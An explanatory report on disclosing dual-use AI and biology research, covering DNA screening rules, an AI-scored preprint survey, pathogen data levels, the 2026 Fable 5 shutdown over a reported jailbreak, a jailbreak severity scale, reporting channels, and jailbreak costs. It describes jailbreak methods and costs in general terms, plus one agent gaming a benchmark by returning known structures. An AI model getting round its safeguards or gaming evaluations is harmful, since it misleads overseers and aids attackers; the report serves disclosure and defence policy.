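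The rules on DNA orders changed over the same period. Guidance from 2023 recommended that everyone in the biotechnology supply chain check their customers. An April 2024 White House framework, listed in the Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, went further, making federal research money conditional on using suppliers that screen. The 2025 order also required a revision of that framework. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025) praised the order for making it harder to obtain the material for a deadly pathogen. In October 2025, Diggans said the revision was still under way.

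Rules on the AI models themselves became looser. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the new administration revoked it in January 2025. A research group that finds a dangerous ability in a biological AI model therefore still relies mostly on its own judgement, its institution and the journal or preprint server it chooses.

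### A search of 52,000 preprints

Biologists increasingly post papers online before any journal has seen them. In the largest attempt to find out how many of these preprints raise dual-use concerns, *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted to the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers first searched for words from US policy and an international export control list, such as the names of germs and techniques. They took the 1,000 most recent matching papers and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC and three concerned enhanced pandemic potential. The other five, which the researchers called governance criteria, concerned sensitive practical details. The model scored every paper three times, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged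 3 or more on at least one criterion.

| Stage | Preprints |
| --- | --- |
| Collected | 52,713 |
| Matched the word search | 2,361 |
| Scored by the AI model | 1,000 |
| Flagged on any criterion | 232 |
| Flagged for DURC | 114 |
| Flagged for enhanced pandemic potential | 142 |
| Flagged for sensitive practical details | 53 |

Some papers appear in more than one of the last three rows. The 232 flagged papers are 23% of the 1,000 scored, not of everything on bioRxiv. If those 1,000 were typical of all 2,361 matches, the model would have flagged about 1% of the whole collection, and about 0.5% for DURC.

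Even 0.5% is roughly 13 times the share that Nature's editors flagged between 2005 and 2008. The two shares measure different things, so the gap does not show that the editors missed most of the risky papers. The editors flagged papers that seemed to need a second look, while the AI model scored how closely each abstract related to a list of worrying topics. One of the flagged abstracts came from a study of how bat coronaviruses cross into other species, which is ordinary public health research.

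The error rate is unknown because Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the flags on a large scale. They did run the method on 500 bioRxiv papers that had not matched the search and 500 papers from a server that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science, and both groups scored close to zero. This shows that the models can tell whether a paper is about dangerous germs, which is much easier than judging whether the paper itself is dangerous.

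Other checks went worse. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the matched papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16, so the share flagged depends heavily on which model does the scoring. GPT-4.1's own scores were not always consistent either. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its consistency ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and only 8 of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest for practical details about synthesis and weapons, where a reviewer would most want a dependable answer. Sharma and colleagues also name some criteria inconsistently. One appears as "host range" in a chart and "enhanced transmissibility" in a table, which leaves some doubt about what the model was measuring.

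The method also misses relevant material. It skips the methods section, where the most useful details usually are, and it filters out papers that avoid the listed words before the AI model is applied. It seems worth developing as an inexpensive way to choose which papers a person should read, but it is a very rough measure of how much dangerous material is online.

### What servers and publishers check now

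bioRxiv already screens submissions for dangerous material, as does medRxiv, its counterpart for medicine. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop on computational biology in 2025 that a worrying paper moves up through further levels of review. He also said the servers need more resources and a better way of knowing what to worry about. Sharma and colleagues are harsher, complaining that neither bioRxiv nor the journals have meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since generative AI arrived.

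The American Society for Microbiology created a standing committee for such papers after the bird flu dispute. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and founding member of the NSABB, said the committee has asked authors to change their manuscripts. This kind of review can miss data that authors deposit separately. Staff at Dryad, a repository for research data in all fields, check every submission for sensitive material and send authors to a more restricted repository if necessary.

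Several people at the workshop thought all of this happened too late. "The publication stage is way too late", Imperiale said, and most reviewers do not really know what the concerns are, he added. Valda Vinson of *Science*, whose journal accepted the IBBIS scheme that year, also wanted risk assessment and access controls to begin before submission. She suggested that funders require guidance on levels of risk, and that preprint servers decide whether a paper needs further assessment before posting it.

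Participants disagreed about whether graded access could work. Sever favoured releasing information in steps, since nobody can undo publication. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory answered that some products can't be released in steps. He said a person either has access to a biological design system or doesn't, and "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control".

Brase's objection is strongest for software that people can copy and run themselves. It is weaker for a paper, which can be divided into parts, as the Microsoft-led team had done with its material. Even then, a non-disclosure agreement only gives people a reason not to share a file and cannot stop them from doing so.

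Jennifer Gibson of Dryad thought graded access would be fairly easy technically, but that it would be difficult to decide who should be responsible for it. She did not want to leave it to researchers, and suggested that universities employ data specialists to help sort material long before publication, as several in the United States have begun to do. Brase doubted that government funders had the expertise or the motivation to take on the job alone. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which builds and funds biological AI models, had struggled to find guidance on releasing them and wrote its own risk framework with outside help.

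### Testing what a model can do

Once a biological AI model is public, a committee may never review the experiments it makes possible. Pannu and colleagues therefore want developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and they think decades of argument over DURC can help determine what to test for.

The main lesson Pannu and colleagues draw from that history is to avoid lists of pathogens. Lists leave gaps, as mousepox and horsepox showed, and can make people feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues would ask instead whether a model helps someone give a pathogen a dangerous property, such as the ability to evade immunity. They took the properties from earlier categories of dual-use research and matched each one with an ability that an AI model might have. When they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the paper's examples in the laboratory.

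Their second recommendation is to test first for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because nobody can test for every possible misuse. Toxins rank lower because they do not spread from person to person. Most of the proteins in the DNA-screening study were toxins, so that study would not have been a top priority for them, even though it uncovered a flaw that companies could fix. The ranking makes sense for deciding which tests to fund first, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which flaws to report privately, because that also depends on whether a fix exists.

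### Grading the data that models learn from

Developers can also limit what a model learns. The makers of the biological AI models ESM3 and Evo 2 left some virus data out of training, and the models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes to build on this by grading pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data.

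The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Despite the name, they do not correspond to the biosafety levels of laboratories.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics choose hosts, survive and escape detection |
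| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
| 4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become worse than the natural strains |

Level 0 data would stay open. Higher levels would add controls, such as logs of who used the data and limits on how much each person could download. The most sensitive data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers run their own programs. They could take out results after a check, but not the data or a model trained on the most hazardous material. England's OpenSAFELY already works like this for health records, though training a large AI model would need far more computing power.

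This arrangement addresses one weakness of the IBBIS scheme, which gives approved applicants the files themselves. It is more secure but less convenient for researchers, and someone has to run the system and check what leaves it.

The restrictions would apply only to new data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related proposal in *Science*, calls for governments and funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and reassess the restrictions regularly. Euronews (2026) covered the campaign as a warning that unrestricted access to certain datasets could help AI systems design dangerous viruses. Exempting existing data avoids a futile attempt to recall what thousands of people have already downloaded, but it also means the plan works only if future data matters more than the data already public.

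Bloomfield and colleagues expect it will, because they think a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to learn the most dangerous skills. They admit that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can do this generally, the levels will need revising, and models may not need some of the data the levels were meant to protect.

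They also made an exception for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Restrictions on it would end so that health officials could share data as it came in. The bird flu dispute shows that this exception is necessary, but it only partly meets the WHO's 2012 complaint, since the Geneva participants wanted the details to spot a pandemic virus before an outbreak began.

Other proposals would grade access at later stages of the same chain. NTI's framework covers access to finished biological AI tools. *BioTIER* (2026) provides 542 expert-chosen prompts to help AI developers identify the tiny fraction of biological information that could contribute to a catastrophe, so that they can give different users different levels of access.

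## The Fable 5 shutdown and the reporting channels that followed

In June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models offline for more than two weeks to comply with a US government order. Officials had acted on a report about a safeguard bypass, and almost nobody outside the government and the companies involved had read it. The biologists had mostly argued about whether to publish a paper. Nobody proposed to publish this report, and the trouble arose because there was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was.

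### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

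On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it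 suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

The Dutch government used export controls in 2012 to delay a bird flu manuscript. The US government instead applied them to the model that had the flaw, and it placed no published restriction on the report.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique.

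Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is awkward because the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 set up only voluntary cooperation on new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. One person familiar with the June 12 letter nevertheless called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

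### Three readings of one report

Officials believed that the bypass opened up parts of the Mythos model that endangered national security. One told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models similar threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon findings convinced officials that more jailbreaks would soon give users access to dangerous hacking abilities.

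They also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said officials would never have acted if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic told officials on June 12 that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results. It then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

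This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Testing a bypass only on flaws that weak models can find doesn't show whether it would also help with flaws that only Mythos can find, the kind that worried officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but an outsider would need results from harder targets to confirm that it could not expose any.

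Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had issued the controls, so its opinion of the old safeguards is evidence against the decision to impose them, though Anthropic is the one reporting it.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and coauthored the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the report after Anthropic sent it to her privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she explains that the test code contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. She thought the prompts were ordinary requests from people defending software, and she denied that the researchers had bypassed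 anything.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's account of its new classifier is right, the classifier did meaningfully fix the behaviour, but its false alarms made the model worse for defenders, as she predicted.

Moussouris's objection to export controls came from experience. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and technology exports, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and emergency response. She served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

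### Interests and unanswered questions

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. That makes a simple commercial motive for taking the report to the government unlikely. Amazon did have a reason to worry about attacks on its customers, because it sells cloud services to many businesses and public bodies. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

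Anthropic had a strong interest in describing the bypass as minor. It wanted its product back on sale and had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. It also had reasons to repair relations with the government afterwards, since it depends on federal contracts and investors would worry about officials switching off its models.

Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow military use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute gave outsiders a reason to want evidence for officials' fears about Fable 5, though it does not show that the fears were insincere. The officials and sources who described the danger to Axios were anonymous.

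Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was publicly criticising. But Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, and she believed no other outside expert had seen it. She and other security specialists signed an open letter asking the commerce secretary to lift the controls. By her account, the colleagues who shared her concern had not yet read the report.

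Outsiders therefore had to choose between descriptions from interested parties. They could not check how often the technique worked, how much skill the manual steps took, whether Amazon had tried it on harder flaws, or whether Amazon considered it as dangerous as officials did.

Amazon could have answered most of these questions by publishing a redacted version that left out the prompts but included the success rates, the difficulty of the flaws and a comparison with other models. Secrecy was protecting very little by then, because Moussouris had publicly described the method within days and, according to Anthropic, an attacker could get the same answers from weaker models.

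### A different outcome for GPT-5.6

The release of the next frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, makes the decision on Fable 5 harder to understand. OpenAI had limited the model to a small group of vetted partners from June 26 at the government's request. The White House cleared a wider release on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, OpenAI disclosed in the accompanying safety document that the UK's AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks before the launch, many of them within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks on its own, including finding software flaws and developing exploits for them.

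This appeared much more serious than the Amazon finding, which Anthropic considered narrow and which produced a single exploit demonstration. The different treatment may have been justified, because AISI had privileged access that ordinary attackers lack, and officials had said in June that only models at the level of Mythos or above worried them. But officials decided both cases at their own discretion, without a public standard for comparing them.

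### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies involved. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

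An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the technique could cause harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
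| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different skills. A jailbreak that greatly helps an expert hacker but takes a specialist in language models to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

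The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise the provisional level serves as a floor, so the assessor can raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The model has produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
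- The developer has no fix that it can deploy soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another known one.

The floor stops a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, but the developer can still give low scores on the axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the draft, point out that developers like to boast about how well their safeguards withstand testing. Both want an independent expert to hear appeals when a developer grades reports itself.

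Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how a jailbreak's score can fall as public tools improve. A jailbreak that found the flaw before its disclosure would have given attackers a major gain in capability, according to SecurityBrief UK. The same jailbreak today scores zero for capability gain, which drops it to CJS-0.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match everything in the report. An official who disagreed would have to show that the technique could do more than the report demonstrated, or give a reason for raising the level. Using the scale in June would have clarified what the two sides disagreed about, though it would not have settled the argument.

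Jailbreaks are scored partly by comparison with other tools. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' comparable models score as less severe, because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to measure uplift, but a low score is then weak evidence of whether a developer's safeguards work.

Discoverability matters most to someone deciding whether to publish. A technique can score zero on this axis while it is secret but gets the full score once it is public, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity without any change to the technique. Anthropic plans to use the severity levels to decide how quickly it responds, and promises to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A researcher who gets a slow answer to a private report could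 therefore get a faster response by posting the technique. A deadline for responding to private reports at every severity level would reduce that temptation.

The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks. Developers have no equivalent shared scale for jailbreaks that elicit help with biological or chemical weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want common standards there too.

### Where a researcher could send a jailbreak in 2026

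Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier model developers that offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Several other organisations were building their own reporting channels.

| Channel | Does it take jailbreak reports? | Can the reporter publish? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Yes, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
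| Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks | Yes, from accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with the company's consent |
| Flaw programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | No | Does not apply |
| FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form | Yes, for any general-purpose AI system | Depends on the recipients' rules |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Member companies share information with each other | No public route for outsiders |
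| GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse | Official documents mention only software vulnerabilities | Rules still unclear in July |

Anthropic launched its cyber programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne when it restored Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, and can tell other affected developers about it. Anthropic pays nothing for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, arguing that the company needed to show after the shutdown that it could handle such reports. The timing supports their explanation, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

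The company's older programmes work differently. In its general bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them to a separate address. It also runs a bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks, whose members may not disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, outside the programme "without express consent". OpenAI's bounty for the same subjects puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA.

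Suppose two academics find a single technique that gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to help with both hacking and nerve agents. They could report the hacking results through Anthropic's cyber programme and publish them later. If they report the nerve agent results to one of the bounties, its NDA may prevent them from ever discussing those results, even to warn the other two companies. Because both sets of results rely on the same technique, an ordinary paper on the hacking results could breach that NDA.

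Weapons instructions remain just as dangerous after a jailbreak is fixed, which is a good reason for stricter rules on biology and chemistry. An NDA should cover those instructions permanently. The same reasoning does not justify permanent secrecy about the jailbreak's existence or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want NDAs to exempt reports to governments and other affected developers.

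Broad NDAs may also deter skilled people from joining bounty programs. After OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments cannot show how many skilled people stay away, and company figures also leave out researchers who never apply.

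Google lets a user who obtains dangerous instructions mark the answer with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form for illegal content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. The feedback button produced no acknowledgement, and neither route let them describe a technique rather than a single answer. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because such problems take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about the time needed, it would benefit from knowing which jailbreaks work.

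Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports. A developer that records a warning about its model creates a document that injured people could later use to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this as a possible explanation for the lack of response they have met. The explanation is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that fear of lawsuits caused any particular company to ignore a report, and a badly staffed inbox would look the same from outside.

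The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for sharing information about jailbreaks and defences. This could get a warning to several developers quickly without the reporter having to contact each one. Outsiders do not know how much the members use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish this, which they could do without revealing any technique.

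### FLARE-AI

A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations about a flaw could spend a day or more filling in their forms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a tool on July 1 that would let researchers write one report for all the organisations.

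To design the form described in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the experts tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Of the 12 existing systems, only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from 7 to 53.

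People filing reports wanted a short form, while those receiving them wanted plenty of detail. FLARE-AI has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant, up to about 30 in all. A developer trying to reproduce a jailbreak needs to know whether the reporter reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

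When the report is finished, the reporter can download it or choose who receives it. The tool preselects developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases that fit the description. Some of the databases publish reports, which helps keep a record of past incidents but is dangerous if a report contains a working prompt, so someone reporting an unfixed universal jailbreak should check the list carefully.

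The form already screens for child sexual abuse material with a question at the start, and directs reporters to the authorities instead of accepting the material. A similar rule for weapons instructions would let developers learn about a jailbreak without every recipient getting copies of its worst outputs.

CERT/CC is one of the recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports arrive in the centre's existing case system. CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security response team then review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, much as they do for software flaws.

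FLARE-AI was only a demonstration when it launched. A few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and its makers were still connecting the rest. Researchers could use it to prepare one standard report but might have to send most copies themselves. Even with a better form, companies must still agree to act on the reports they receive.

### The federal clearinghouse

The June 2 executive order also gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. Its job is to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", check them, and help distribute patches. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury, the Defense Department, and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, run it.

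Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions jailbreaks. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun collecting "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" from across industries and ranking them by priority. Its published scope therefore does not include reports of safeguard bypasses. If a jailbroken model finds a new flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could handle that flaw but has no stated role in fixing the model.

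Two statements suggest that this could change. In a single passage, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. Carnegie Mellon University described FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as well placed to join the federal reporting chain. Neither statement establishes that officials will accept jailbreak reports. Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" but did not name the clearinghouse as the recipient.

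Its rules for software flaws were also unclear at first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement left open how companies would join and what rules would govern information sharing. Just before the launch, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, had warned that the clearinghouse could end up working "like a committee", collecting reports and then stalling over what to do with them. HackerOne sells disclosure services and would gain if the government relied more on such expertise, but her concern about what happens after flaws are found was reasonable. In August, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what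 to patch first.

Adding jailbreaks to the clearinghouse would require changing more than the intake form. The clearinghouse exists to get patches to the many organisations that run vulnerable software. When a developer hosts its own model, only the developer can repair it, so sending full details of a jailbreak to hospitals or banks would let more people see those details without helping anyone fix the model.

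### Pliny's two decisions

In June, Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 announced by Pliny the Liberator, an independent jailbreaker. Pliny had posted screenshots and the model's alleged system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its tone and rules for refusing. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a real jailbreak must defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like biological weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. The company said Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after conversational refusals, a limitation of nearly all such models. Its draft severity scale also excludes techniques that reveal system prompts, which Anthropic publishes itself.

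In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. If the claim was true, withholding the technique was safer than posting it before any developer had a fix. But other people cannot examine the technique and debate what it proves, as they could with the June screenshots, and the affected developers cannot fix the vulnerability unless someone gives them the details privately.

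## Where the comparison with biology holds and where it fails

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can often block it for every user within weeks. Nobody can do that for a virus, so a temporary embargo makes more sense for most jailbreaks than it did for the bird flu papers. This advantage doesn't extend to models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't fix those copies. The two fields also differ in who controls the research and who would prefer to keep it secret.

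How well the comparison holds depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, while anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it themselves.

| | Method for a more dangerous pathogen | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a fix? | Sometimes a vaccine or drug, but the method still works | Usually, though variants may get through | No |
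| How fast does it reach users? | Person by person | Immediately, once the developer installs it | It never reaches existing copies |
| What does misuse take? | A laboratory and practical skill | An account, plus a laboratory if the aim is a biological weapon | A computer that can run the model, plus the same laboratory |
| Can others rediscover it? | Specialist groups can | Cheaply if safeguards are weak, with much more work if they are strong | Very easily |
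| Who controls the research? | Funders, institutions and regulators | The developer, partly, through accounts and special access | Almost nobody |
| Who gains from silence? | Occasionally an author with rivals | The developer | The developer, though less |

### Fixes and how they spread

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and the evidence mostly supports them. From May to August 2025, AISI tested the biological safeguards of two OpenAI products and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the repairs, which included changes to the products, better enforcement of usage policies and further training for the classifiers. CAISI also reported an attack that could hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But that attack relied partly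 on two ordinary software flaws, so the speed of the repair is weak evidence of how long a jailbreak takes to fix.

FAR.AI tested four frontier models in July 2026 and found that every weakness was to a known class of attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), other developers were already using defences against each class. The developers with the weakest safeguards could therefore fix many of their weaknesses by copying their competitors' defences.

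A fix for one jailbreak rarely prevents the next. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI responded with several updates. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. OpenAI later improved its models' own refusals, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past these refusals, although other safeguards might have blocked it.

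These repairs make the next attack harder. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a known universal jailbreak to one model. Jailbreaking a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new technique, but it was still possible. The DNA-screening patches also left some gaps.

Open-weight models are closer to the pathogen case. Their developers cannot patch copies on other people's computers, and users can easily remove the refusal training or switch off any extra monitoring. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, estimates that they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. They are also not far behind closed models in ability. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

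Before release, developers of open-weight models can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though the effect might not last if someone trains the model further.

### Skill and equipment

Making a virus spread between ferrets took specialist laboratories and years of training, whereas finding a jailbreak can take very little. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combined known techniques, then estimated how much an attacker using it would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

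Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the areas tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

The gap between developers is probably real, because all four models faced the same attacks. The dollar amounts are less certain. An attacker would first need a comparable toolkit, which raises the true cost. But FAR.AI held some attacks back, and an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, both of which could lower it. The companies have released newer models since July.

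A jailbreak is also only the first step in an attack. A hacker can do the rest on a computer, but someone who wants a biological weapon still has to physically make it. The comparison with pathogen research therefore fits biological misuse much better than cyberattacks.

### Rediscovery

Withholding a method achieves little if other people soon find it. In biology, those people have usually needed their own laboratory. Two groups independently made H5N1 spread between ferrets, and FDA scientists worked out the botulinum sequence that California researchers had withheld.

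AI has made some of this work much easier, at least for software. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI coding agents to rebuild three biological AI tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the same type of training data as the original tool and no internet access. It received either the whole paper describing the tool or only the abstract. The team compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main performance measure.

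All four agents roughly matched a molecule-design tool whose code had never been public, even when given only the abstract. On a protein-design tool of medium complexity, only Claude Opus 5 matched the original on average, and it too could do so from the abstract alone. An attempt cost about $13 for the first tool and $19 for the second. No agent clearly reproduced the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it, but only by returning known protein structures instead of building a working generator.

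The agents may have remembered published code for two of the tools, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that some did. Memory is a weaker explanation for the molecule-design tool. The agents were also given the training data, which made the task easier than it would be for someone with only a paper. Still, keeping code private now protects a simple tool much less than its developer might expect. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that AI agents can also rebuild published jailbreak attacks from the descriptions in papers.

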